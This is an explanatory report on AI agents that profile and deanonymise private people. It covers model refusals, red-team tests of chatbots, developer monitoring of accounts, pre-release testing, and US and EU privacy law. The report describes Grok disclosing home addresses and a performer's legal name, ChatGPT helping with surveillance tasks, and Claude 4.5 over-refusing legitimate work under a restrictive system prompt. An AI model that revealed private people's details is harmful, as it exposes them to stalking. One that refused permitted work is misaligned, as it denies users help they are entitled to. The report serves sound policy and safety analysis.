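Services could pool their query logs to detect such sequences, but a shared record of who looks up whom would be more dangerous than most of the data it was meant to protect. The full sequence exists only where the agent runs, which may be the breeder's own computer or the servers of the company that supplies the model.

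## Refusals and monitoring by AI developers

If the breeder's agent runs on a developer's servers, the developer can train its model to refuse to identify people like Hanna Vesely, or check the account's records afterwards for attempts to do so.

Refusals and monitoring are both hard because each step is ordinary. The breeder asks the agent to summarise a forum member's posts, search for animal hospitals in a city and compare a description with a staff page. Someone new to greyhounds might ask for the summary, a nurse looking for work for the list of hospitals, and a recruiter for the comparison. Only the sequence of requests suggests the purpose, and a dog owner who wanted to thank Hanna for good advice might make the same requests. Researchers have also got past models' refusals in several studies.

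### Refusals in the matching experiments

When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on redacted interviews with 33 scientists, it named no one in 22 of the runs. They counted refusals together with runs in which the agent found nobody, so this figure doesn't show how often the agent refused.

Ko and colleagues tested three models on InferLink, their benchmark of paired tables. Of 360 explicit requests to find a person, the models refused 19 (about 5%) on safety grounds. They refused nothing in the 180 benign conversations, although they identified somebody in 78 of them.

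Claude 4.5 never refused when the user named a target, but it refused 4 of the 60 requests to find anyone who appeared in both tables, even though these requests seem less likely to hurt someone. In one set of 20 conversations, it identified the right person every time but refused once, so one conversation contained both a refusal and the answer.

### Asking a chatbot for an address

*Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré (December 2025), reported a test of xAI's chatbot Grok on 33 people who were not public figures. The prompts were as short as a name and the word "address". Grok flatly refused once. It gave a correct, current home address for 10 of the people, an old address for 7 and a correct work address for 4. In about a dozen cases it gave addresses and other details of the wrong people, often as a list of people with similar names.

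Grok often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similarly simple requests, though Harrison Dupré doesn't report how many names were tested on each.

In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) points out that Grok cited a data broker as its source for some of the addresses. Sherman then asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four declined.

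When Sherman asked where else to find an address, Gemini named four people-search sites and suggested property, court and voter records. ChatGPT first suggested asking the person, then described the same kinds of sources without naming a company. It listed ten companies when Sherman asked for them. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's answer because it adds a step, but that step is just one more question, and a search engine would also return such a list. Sherman's questions never named a person, so they don't show how either chatbot would treat someone obviously looking for a particular woman.

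A model can also disclose personal details when nobody has asked for them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, which relies on a single press report, Grok publicly revealed an adult performer's legal name and birth date in February 2026. The performer had worked to keep both private and reported that impersonation accounts appeared afterwards. Training Grok to refuse requests for personal data might not have prevented this, because nobody had made one.

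Requests for tools seem to meet less resistance than requests for addresses. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance tasks between March and May 2026 and got substantive help with 33. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a complete program to attach names and breach histories to a list of phone numbers. It mentioned legal, policy or ethical concerns in only 24 of the 55 answers.

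Hussain chose the tasks to cover many kinds of surveillance, ran each one once and included some with lawful uses, such as designing a camera network, so the 60% isn't a general rate of compliance. But the pattern fits Anthropic's account of the Iranian unit in Qom, in which Claude refused the unit's explicit profiling requests but still helped with much of the software. All these tests predate the models available in December 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on those models.

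### An instruction not to link records

A company that deploys an agent can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Ko and colleagues wrote one for InferLink, instructing the agents not to match the identified and anonymous tables on their shared columns, to refuse requests to identify a specific person, and to offer statistics about groups instead. They changed nothing else. The table shows the averages before and after, with task completion scored from 0 to 1.

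| Request | Model | People identified | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Benign analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Benign analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Open search | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| Open search | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Open search | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Named target | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
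| Named target | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Named target | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

On the benign tasks, the instruction prevented about 42 identifications in 60 conversations with Claude 4.5 and reduced task completion by the equivalent of three tasks. GPT-5 had identified only 8 people without the instruction, and preventing those identifications reduced task completion by the equivalent of six tasks. A company that applies the same instruction to every model may therefore lose more task completion on the models that need the instruction least.

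Claude 4.5's score on named targets fell from 0.99 to 0.45, which Ko and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. It is hard to judge whether the refusals were excessive, because the user had asked the agent to find someone and the system prompt included an instruction to refuse. GPT-5 still scored 0.82 while identifying almost nobody, so the score must have included credit for other useful work, which Claude 4.5 apparently refused along with the search.

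The instruction also matched the test unusually well, because it told the agents to expect the one identified file and one anonymous file they were given. At Hanna's hospital, the analyst's survey and staff rota would carry no such labels, and an agent might not recognise that a file of employee numbers counts as identified. A hospital that wants to avoid accidents could still adopt an instruction like this today, but it wouldn't stop the breeder, who chooses the agent and won't include the instruction.

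### What developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, come close to explicitly banning aggregation. Users may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without authorization. OpenAI also prohibits inferring people's sensitive attributes, and requires its approval for any police, intelligence or national security use.

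It isn't clear how this rule applies to Hanna. Her forum posts and her employer's staff page are public, and only combining them reveals who criticised the breeder. If "private information" includes conclusions drawn from public records, the rule covers the breeder, but also a reporter who investigates a minister without permission. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. Its published example concerns police, intelligence and national security work, so an approved police force has a clearer route to an exception than a freelance journalist.

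Anthropic revised its usage policy with effect from 12 November. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and the revision draws on misuse the company had seen in the past year, including surveillance. Anthropic's *usage policy update* from the previous year listed surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring among the areas it restricted in police work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, considers the reworded surveillance section one of the most important changes for companies building on Claude, because customers and lawyers can now hold those companies to the explicit text.

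Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic has at the same time removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses, which carry extra requirements.

A written rule is weak evidence of what a model will do. Harrison Dupré notes that xAI's terms already prohibited "violating a person's privacy" when Grok was giving out home addresses.

### Watching a whole account

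To enforce such rules, developers have to find violations among a great deal of ordinary use. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a dedicated team monitors for violations, and the company can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it would combine automated and manual checks. Neither policy gives figures for how much profiling the checks catch.

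Reviewing an account's activity as a whole can reveal a purpose that is not clear from any single request. Hussain cites OpenAI's February 2025 ban on accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a program for monitoring social media. The operators had also reportedly used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate announcements of protests. Each task was routine, but together they suggested that the program was meant to find human rights demonstrations on behalf of the Chinese authorities.

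Most accounts are harder to interpret. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is used to profile a private person, and a detector flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of all others. Among a million accounts, it flags 90 of the 100 used for profiling and about 10,000 others, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. If the developer closes flagged accounts automatically, it punishes thousands of innocent users, and if employees check each account first, they read those users' conversations.

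Those conversations can be very revealing. Ko and colleagues' agent identified a member of their own group from masked chat logs. The people whose searches resemble profiling may also be the ones with the most to lose if a stranger reads them, such as a woman checking whether a violent former partner has moved nearby, or a reporter trying to protect a source. A developer also has to keep records for months to connect a search in March with another in May, and someone could steal them in that time.

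A developer could reduce the exposure by having a model read each conversation and store only a risk score, with a person reading the text only when the score is high. That limits how much employees see, but it makes it harder for the developer to explain to banned users what they did wrong. The developer can also examine only what passes through its own models. If the breeder uses an agent to find Hanna's name and then looks up her number by hand, the developer sees only the search for her name.

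### Good reasons to look for someone

Some people have good reasons to look for a private individual. A shop may want to detect fake reviews by checking whether anonymous reviewers are real customers. 爱范儿 reports that the father of one dossier volunteer is still missing. An agent that can compile a dossier might help look for him.

But a man searching for a missing wife may be the reason she left, and a model can't detect this from his request. A developer could restrict such searches to organisations that ask the person they find for permission before passing on an address. Relatives would then have to wait for an organisation to take the case, and some would get no answer.

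On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records concerning Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had died in prison while facing sex-trafficking charges. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that *The New York Times* built to search these records. The agent uses a language model to turn a reporter's question into database queries on the released files, the newspaper's archive and headlines from other outlets, then writes a report with citations.

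Reporters often entered just a name. The agent told them what the files contained about that person, who appeared alongside them and what nobody had yet reported. Between its launch on 9 February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked it 4,500 questions. About 60 reports on named people or organisations came out of the early weeks, and at least 20 of them contributed to published articles. In one case the agent compared writing styles to look for the author of an anonymous document, and found similar writing in a file where the name was visible.

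A model that refused to profile named people would have been useless for much of this work, and one that refused to identify anonymous authors would have blocked the comparison of writing styles. The safeguards that made the work defensible were largely outside the model. The newspaper told its reporters not to trust statistics from the agent, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check every finding against the original documents and add their own reporting. It also had editors who could stop an unproven allegation, which the breeder does not. Many of the queries that led to no story concerned living people and unproven allegations, and Nguyen and colleagues report that most leads did not hold up when checked.

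Several of the paper's authors work for the newspaper, and they don't report how many errors the agent made. They estimate that a filter for removing repeated pages was right about only 28% of the pages it flagged, so the agent could skip new pages when searching for new information about someone.

The volunteers who had read their own dossiers were warier of this kind of work. 爱范儿 reports that 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. If all 89 people who completed the questionnaire answered, about 37 chose refusal, 12 chose help, and 40 chose neither. Their agreement to let an agent investigate them suggests they were more tolerant than average, but they had also just seen what it could find. They were answering about profiling in general, and might feel differently about a newspaper searching official records on a powerful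 man's associates.

The word "usually" allows exceptions, but a freelance reporter or someone looking for a missing father has less evidence to support a request for one than a large newspaper, which can sign a contract and show its editorial rules.

### Testing models before release

Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to prioritize preventing the use of their models for intrusive investigation of ordinary people. Under the proposal, according to 爱范儿, companies would test each model for this misuse before release, as they do for cyberattacks.

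A developer could measure a new model's ability by giving it the 88 questions from the contest with private investigators and calculating the cost of each correct answer. This would show how fast the cost is falling, but the developer could do little about a bad result. The agent succeeds by searching, comparing sources and checking its guesses, which are skills that scientists and newspapers also pay for, so a developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at research in general.

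A test of whether a model is willing to profile people would be easier to act on. Harrison Dupré needed only 33 names to show that Grok behaved differently from its rivals, and xAI could have run the same test on consenting people before release. Developers can already use InferLink to test for identifications that nobody requested, and it exposes no one because all the people in it are fictional. Neither test covers a search spread over many steps, which would need a longer test with the same web access and databases that users will have.

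The results should include legitimate requests that the model refused. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, including requests like those from the Epstein reporters. A developer should also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, since later models may learn the answers to published questions. If the questions are about real volunteers, the developer will hold a growing file of intimate facts about them, which also needs protection.

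### When the user runs the model

Someone who runs a downloadable model writes the system prompt, has no account to lose and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Mali's intelligence service already gets its dossiers from a downloadable model. The developer can't recall copies after release, so testing beforehand is its last chance to act on what it finds. It could withhold the model, but that would also affect newspapers and hospitals that run models on their own machines to keep sensitive files from AI companies.

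Refusals by the big chatbots can still protect Hanna if the alternative is enough trouble. Suppose every hosted model refused, and the breeder had to spend an afternoon, worth €50 to them, setting up a downloadable one. With the same one-in-three chance of success, the €5 search would be worthwhile only if the critic's name were worth at least €165 to the breeder, compared with €15 when no setup is needed. The breeder would pay only €60, so they would probably give up unless somebody shared a tool that needs no setup.

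## Laws on combining public and purchased data

No provider can cut off a breeder who runs a downloadable model, but a court can still punish the breeder for breaking the law. It is less clear that searching for Hanna Vesely is illegal, since anyone may read her forum posts and her employer's staff page. Privacy laws mostly protect particular kinds of record, such as medical files, and a dossier can do harm without containing any of them. To prevent that harm, the law has to treat a compilation as more intrusive than the separate facts in it. Courts in the United States and the European Union have done so, though the American rulings mostly restrain the government, not private searchers.

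### One FBI file and many courthouses

American journalists asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They argued that Medico had no privacy interest in a list of his arrests and convictions, because such information is largely public. In *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. It distinguished records that had to be searched for in courthouses and police stations across the country from a computerised summary in one place, and held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records.

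The court treated a compilation as more sensitive than the separate facts in it, but the ruling only covers what federal agencies must release under the Freedom of Information Act. A company that collects the same facts from the courthouses can generally sell them.

The reasoning also depends on how hard the search is. If an agent can check thousands of court websites overnight, a lawyer could argue that the FBI's summary no longer reveals anything obscure. Another could reply that the government should be more careful with its own files now that the other obstacles have gone. The 1989 ruling partly supports both arguments, because the justices described obscurity as a fact about the records of their time and didn't require anyone to preserve it.

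### From 28 days to two hours

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant for a search. Watching a car on a public road traditionally didn't count as a search, since anybody could see the car. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court had to decide whether this was still true when police used a GPS device to track a suspect's car for 28 days.

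The court held that a driver does not expose a whole month of trips to the public, for two reasons. The chance that a stranger would observe every trip is practically zero. The trips also reveal more together than separately. For example, weekly visits to a clinic suggest an illness in a way that one visit does not. Lawyers call this second argument the mosaic theory. The government had long used a similar argument to keep harmless documents secret, saying that a spy could combine them.

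The same case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). The Court ruled against the police because they had physically attached the device to the car, but five justices also accepted that long-term tracking invades privacy. Justice Alito argued that following someone for weeks had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", which explains practical obscurity in terms of effort and expense. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court extended this protection to location records held by phone companies, holding that obtaining seven days of records was a search and leaving shorter periods undecided.

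The main objection to the mosaic theory is that no one can say how much surveillance amounts to a search. If tracking a car for one trip is not a search but tracking it for 28 days is, some trip in between must have made the difference, and the officer following the car can't know which. It is also unclear how to add up different sources, such as a day of licence-plate readings and a week of footage from a camera on a pole.

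In June 2026 the Supreme Court avoided the problem for phone locations in *Chatrie v. United States* by protecting even short records. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and police had no suspect. They got a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google first gave them an hour of location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union. Police chose some of these phones and received two hours of movements for each, including movements outside that area. They then narrowed the list again and got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

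An appeals panel ruled in 2024 that obtaining Chatrie's data was not a search. The panel relied on the mosaic theory, reasoning that one trip viewed in isolation doesn't reveal a person's habits, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The government made much the same argument to the Supreme Court. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered with the old objection to the mosaic theory. She asked whether, if the limit were six hours, an officer could ask for a whole morning, skip half an hour and then ask for the whole afternoon, and whether state and federal investigators would each get their own six hours. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, and the majority held that it didn't matter how short the period was.

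In *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, the law firm Stevens & Lee thinks the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. Courts do have less need to count days of phone data, but the majority's reasoning still depends on a compilation. The two hours of data troubled the justices partly because police could choose them, in hindsight, from a database covering everywhere a person had been.

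The anonymous stages of the process also protected people less than they seemed to. Google recorded a location about every two minutes, so two hours would yield about 60 points. Some of the paths in this case led to private homes, a school and a hospital. De Montjoye and colleagues needed only four points, spread over a longer period, to single out 95% of people in their phone records. An agent with access to a property register could probably identify some of the people from their paths before Google named anyone.

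The ruling didn't settle whether the warrant was valid, and the Supreme Court sent that question back to the appeals court. Google can no longer answer such warrants because it moved the data onto users' phones in July 2025. Justice Alito asked in dissent why a person's search history or payment records should get less protection than two hours of movements. The ruling doesn't protect forum posts that anyone can read, however many of them an officer's AI agent combines, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to the breeder.

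### Public data under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. A company that collects such information needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It must normally tell the person within a month what it has collected and where it came from. The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from public web pages to build a face-search engine, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview denied that European regulators had authority over it, which shows how hard it is to enforce the rules abroad.

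The EU's Court of Justice recognised the harm of aggregation in *Google Spain* (2014). A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The newspaper had published them lawfully and could keep them online, but the Court held that Google could have to remove the links from searches for his name. It reasoned that search results give a structured overview of someone's life from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect, which describes a 12,800-word dossier better than it describes a page of links.

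In a 2022 ruling (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly, by comparison or deduction, get the same strict protection as data that reveal it directly. The case came from Lithuania, which required people in certain public positions to declare their interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could infer the person's sexual orientation.

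That rule covers much of what agents do, and it could cover nearly everything, because the ruling set no limit on how difficult the deduction may be. A hotel booking like the one in the study by Huang and colleagues can suggest diabetes. If any record from which a good model can deduce an illness is health data, the hotel needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to handle the booking. If only obvious deductions count, the rule doesn't protect people from models that can make less obvious ones, even though those models are the reason people need protection.

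### When a coded comment identifies someone

The GDPR applies only to data about identifiable people, so it doesn't cover anonymous data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to a consultancy, but kept the list that linked codes to names. The Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has a means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. Because the agency could identify the commenters, it still had to tell them beforehand who would receive their comments.

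The test includes cost, time and the available technology. In an earlier case, *Breyer* (2016), the Court said that a means isn't reasonably likely to be used if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant. This made sense when an investigator needed several days to identify the author of a comment. For Lermen and colleagues' agent, the cost per correct name on Hacker News works out at about $1.50 to $6, which is not disproportionate.

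A low cost per match doesn't settle whether data are personal. D'Entremont and colleagues paid only €105 per match in Google's search data but found fewer than 1 in 1,000 of their targets. The GDPR doesn't set a percentage of people who must be identifiable for data to count as personal, so a court might call these data personal because matches cost so little, or anonymous because so few people were found.

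Whether a file counts as personal data can also change while the file stays the same. On Wen and Li's masked interviews, a model from July 2026 identified about three times as many speakers as one from April 2025. An organisation that received such a file as anonymous data could therefore be holding personal data 15 months later. It would then owe duties to people whose names it doesn't know. The GDPR doesn't require it to identify them just to comply, so most of them would never learn that it holds their personal data.

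In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the holder-by-holder test to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, data would not be personal for a company that lacks reasonable means of identifying people, even if a later recipient has them. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject that change. A hospital could argue that it cannot work out who wrote its survey responses, and pass them to a contractor that can. But almost any company can now rent an agent for a few dollars, so few may be able to say honestly that they lack the means.

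### Deletion from every broker at once

EPIC (2026) notes that U.S. federal privacy laws generally don't regulate the commercial aggregation of personal data or its sale to government agencies. Some statutes cover particular sectors or types of data. California's Delete Act of 2023 goes further by regulating the data brokers that compile personal data.

Data brokers must register with California's privacy agency. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use a state website to ask every registered broker to delete their data with one request. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting any new data they get about the same person. The fine is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days would owe $60 million.

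The website saves a person from having to find hundreds of companies and write to each one. But brokers may keep information from public records, such as voter rolls, and companies may keep what they collected from their own customers. An agent could rebuild part of a deleted profile from those records. The people who trade the pet shop's stolen file will not register with the state, so deletion requests made through the website will not reach them.

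### Buying what police would need a warrant to demand

Police who want phone locations from Google need a warrant. In Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology compares buying similar data from a broker to paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge for permission to search the flat. Brokers get the data from ordinary apps. Some apps contain a broker's code that reports the phone's location. Others sell advertising space through automated auctions, which can send the phone's location and advertising ID to many potential buyers, who can record them even if they don't win.

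Border and immigration agencies have bought location data. As Resch explains, agencies rely on the difference between compelling a company to hand over records and paying for them. No court appears to have directly decided whether buying the data is a search. The distinction is harder to defend after *Chatrie*, because an agency needs a warrant to demand two hours of a person's location records but can buy months of them without one. The best argument for the distinction is that police shouldn't be the only people forbidden to buy what any advertiser can, though police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

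Agencies can also buy data that someone has already combined. Tech Policy Press' *Congress has one chance to require a warrant* gives the example of a profile combining a person's utility bills, car registration, credit information and past addresses. In August 2026, a group of organisations wrote to senators about reports that the US immigration authorities had signed a multi-year contract for CLEAR, a commercial platform that can aggregate information about millions of people. In the letter, EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), they asked Congress to ban such purchases. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, a working group set up by the Director of National Intelligence's office warned that nobody in the intelligence community knows exactly what data agencies have bought or how they use it.

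People on both the left and the right oppose letting the government buy personal data without a warrant. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* calls the practice an end-run around the Fourth Amendment. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a warrant for these purchases, but it didn't become law. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* lists several newer bills, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

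Supporters hoped to attach these reforms to the renewal of Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The two subjects are separate, but Congress was expected to have no choice but to renew 702. Instead it let the law lapse on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because a court had approved a year of it in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. In November, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), senior Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took office. If Congress renewed the law without the reforms, their supporters would need to find another bill that Congress has to pass.

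A ban on buying data would still leave agencies free to use public data, such as Hanna's forum posts, which an analyst could collect with an agent.

### What "lawful" allowed Claude to do

This gap in the law was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

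Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February that defence agencies were already using Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it said it supported all lawful national security uses except fully autonomous weapons and the mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

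Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* quotes the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, summed up its request as "Allow the Pentagon to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes" and denied that it wanted to spy on Americans. Emil Michael, an under secretary, argued that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal, so the Pentagon would never engage in it.

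If Michael was right, the department would have given up nothing by accepting Anthropic's restriction. But Anthropic had pointed out, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines*, that agencies may already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. A model could combine those records into a profile of each person. Whether that counts as "mass surveillance" depends on the definition, and no court has squarely ruled on whether it is legal. A promise to obey the law therefore didn't rule out the profiling Anthropic said it feared.

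The department also had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a contractor that interprets its own restrictions gains some control over defence policy. Anthropic's position was weak in that it sought contractual restrictions that Congress hadn't enacted.

Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. The vote was 2 to 1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk under a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The case concerned the exclusion of a supplier and did not address what an agency may do with purchased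 data. The department can still use another company's model, or a downloadable one, to work with that data.

### A stalker, an employer and an agency

The table applies American law to three people who want to know about Hanna. It is simplified, and state laws differ.

| Act | Stalker with a downloadable model | Employer screening applicants | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine public posts and web pages | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful without a warrant |
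| Buy a profile from a broker | Often possible | Needs her written permission if it is a background report | Done without a warrant; unsettled for phone locations |
| Get her phone's movements from the company that stores them | A crime if done by hacking or deception | The same | A search, which normally needs a warrant |
| Act on the result | A crime if it amounts to stalking or threats | Unlawful if it discriminates, for example by religion | Open to challenge if the search was illegal |

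A stalker can find Hanna's address before committing a crime under the federal stalking statute. The statute requires a pattern of conduct and an intent to harm, harass or intimidate, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to one search that Hanna never learns about. Some countries have laws that apply earlier. In Germany, it is a crime to obtain stolen data in order to harm someone if the data aren't generally accessible, which might cover the pet shop's file. The United Kingdom has made it an offence to re-identify data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. This bans linkage itself, with exceptions for journalism and security research. The offence fits the masked interviews better than a forum account whose owner simply chose a pseudonym.

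The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it might not apply to a jealous neighbour. The exemption probably wouldn't cover the breeder, because identifying an anonymous critic of one's business isn't purely personal.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile information about people for employers, even from public sources, so it can regulate a compilation when it doesn't regulate the separate facts. The employer needs the applicant's written permission and must show her the report before rejecting her because of it. The company that compiles the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had sold profiles to employers without following these rules.

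But the Act regulates companies that supply reports to others. An employer that runs its own agent on Hanna's name is generally not supplying a report to anyone, so she loses the right to see what the agent compiled. When investigation was expensive, employers had good reason to buy reports from specialists, and the law protected applicants when they did. Employers don't need the specialists when an agent can compile a dossier for $100. If the dossier falsely states that Hanna's last employer dismissed her, she may never find out. In the EU, the employer would normally have to tell her about the file and give her a copy on request.

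The agency has the most freedom where its data are public or purchased. If an agent links Hanna's posts to her name and an analyst adds purchased location data, no judge has to be involved. A defendant might learn about the purchase at trial, but people the agency only watches don't get that chance. British law is no stricter on this point. Privacy International found that the UK government exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its rules on AI.

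### Who loses when public facts become harder to combine

Many lawyers argue that people should be free to combine public facts, because finding connections and writing about them is speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The Court reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech under the First Amendment. A general US ban on compiling dossiers would probably fail for similar reasons, since it would also cover biographies.

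A narrow law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a broad one, particularly if it targets threats, stolen records or government purchases of data. For example, the First Amendment doesn't give the FBI a right to buy location data.

Privacy protections also reduce public scrutiny, as the landmark rulings illustrate. The journalists who wanted Medico's record were investigating a defence contractor and a congressman. Lithuania published officials' declarations to prevent corruption, and the name of an official's partner can reveal who benefits from a contract. *Google Spain* lets people ask a search engine to hide embarrassing but accurate articles. The Court made an exception for people in public life, but Google makes the first decision on each request, and readers don't know which links are missing.

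*The New York Times*'s agent for the Epstein files links names across millions of pages. A rule that stopped the breeder from doing the same to Hanna would need an exception for the newspaper. European law has an exception for journalism, but somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist. A blogger who combines sales records, old advertisements and court files to expose a cruel dog breeder has as good a claim to do so as Hanna has to criticise a breeder, yet the breeder would object to the dossier.

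Lawmakers can avoid some of this by punishing what people do with a dossier instead of the act of compiling it. That protects the blogger and leaves public records open. But Hanna gets help only after someone has used the dossier against her, and only if she can show who did it.
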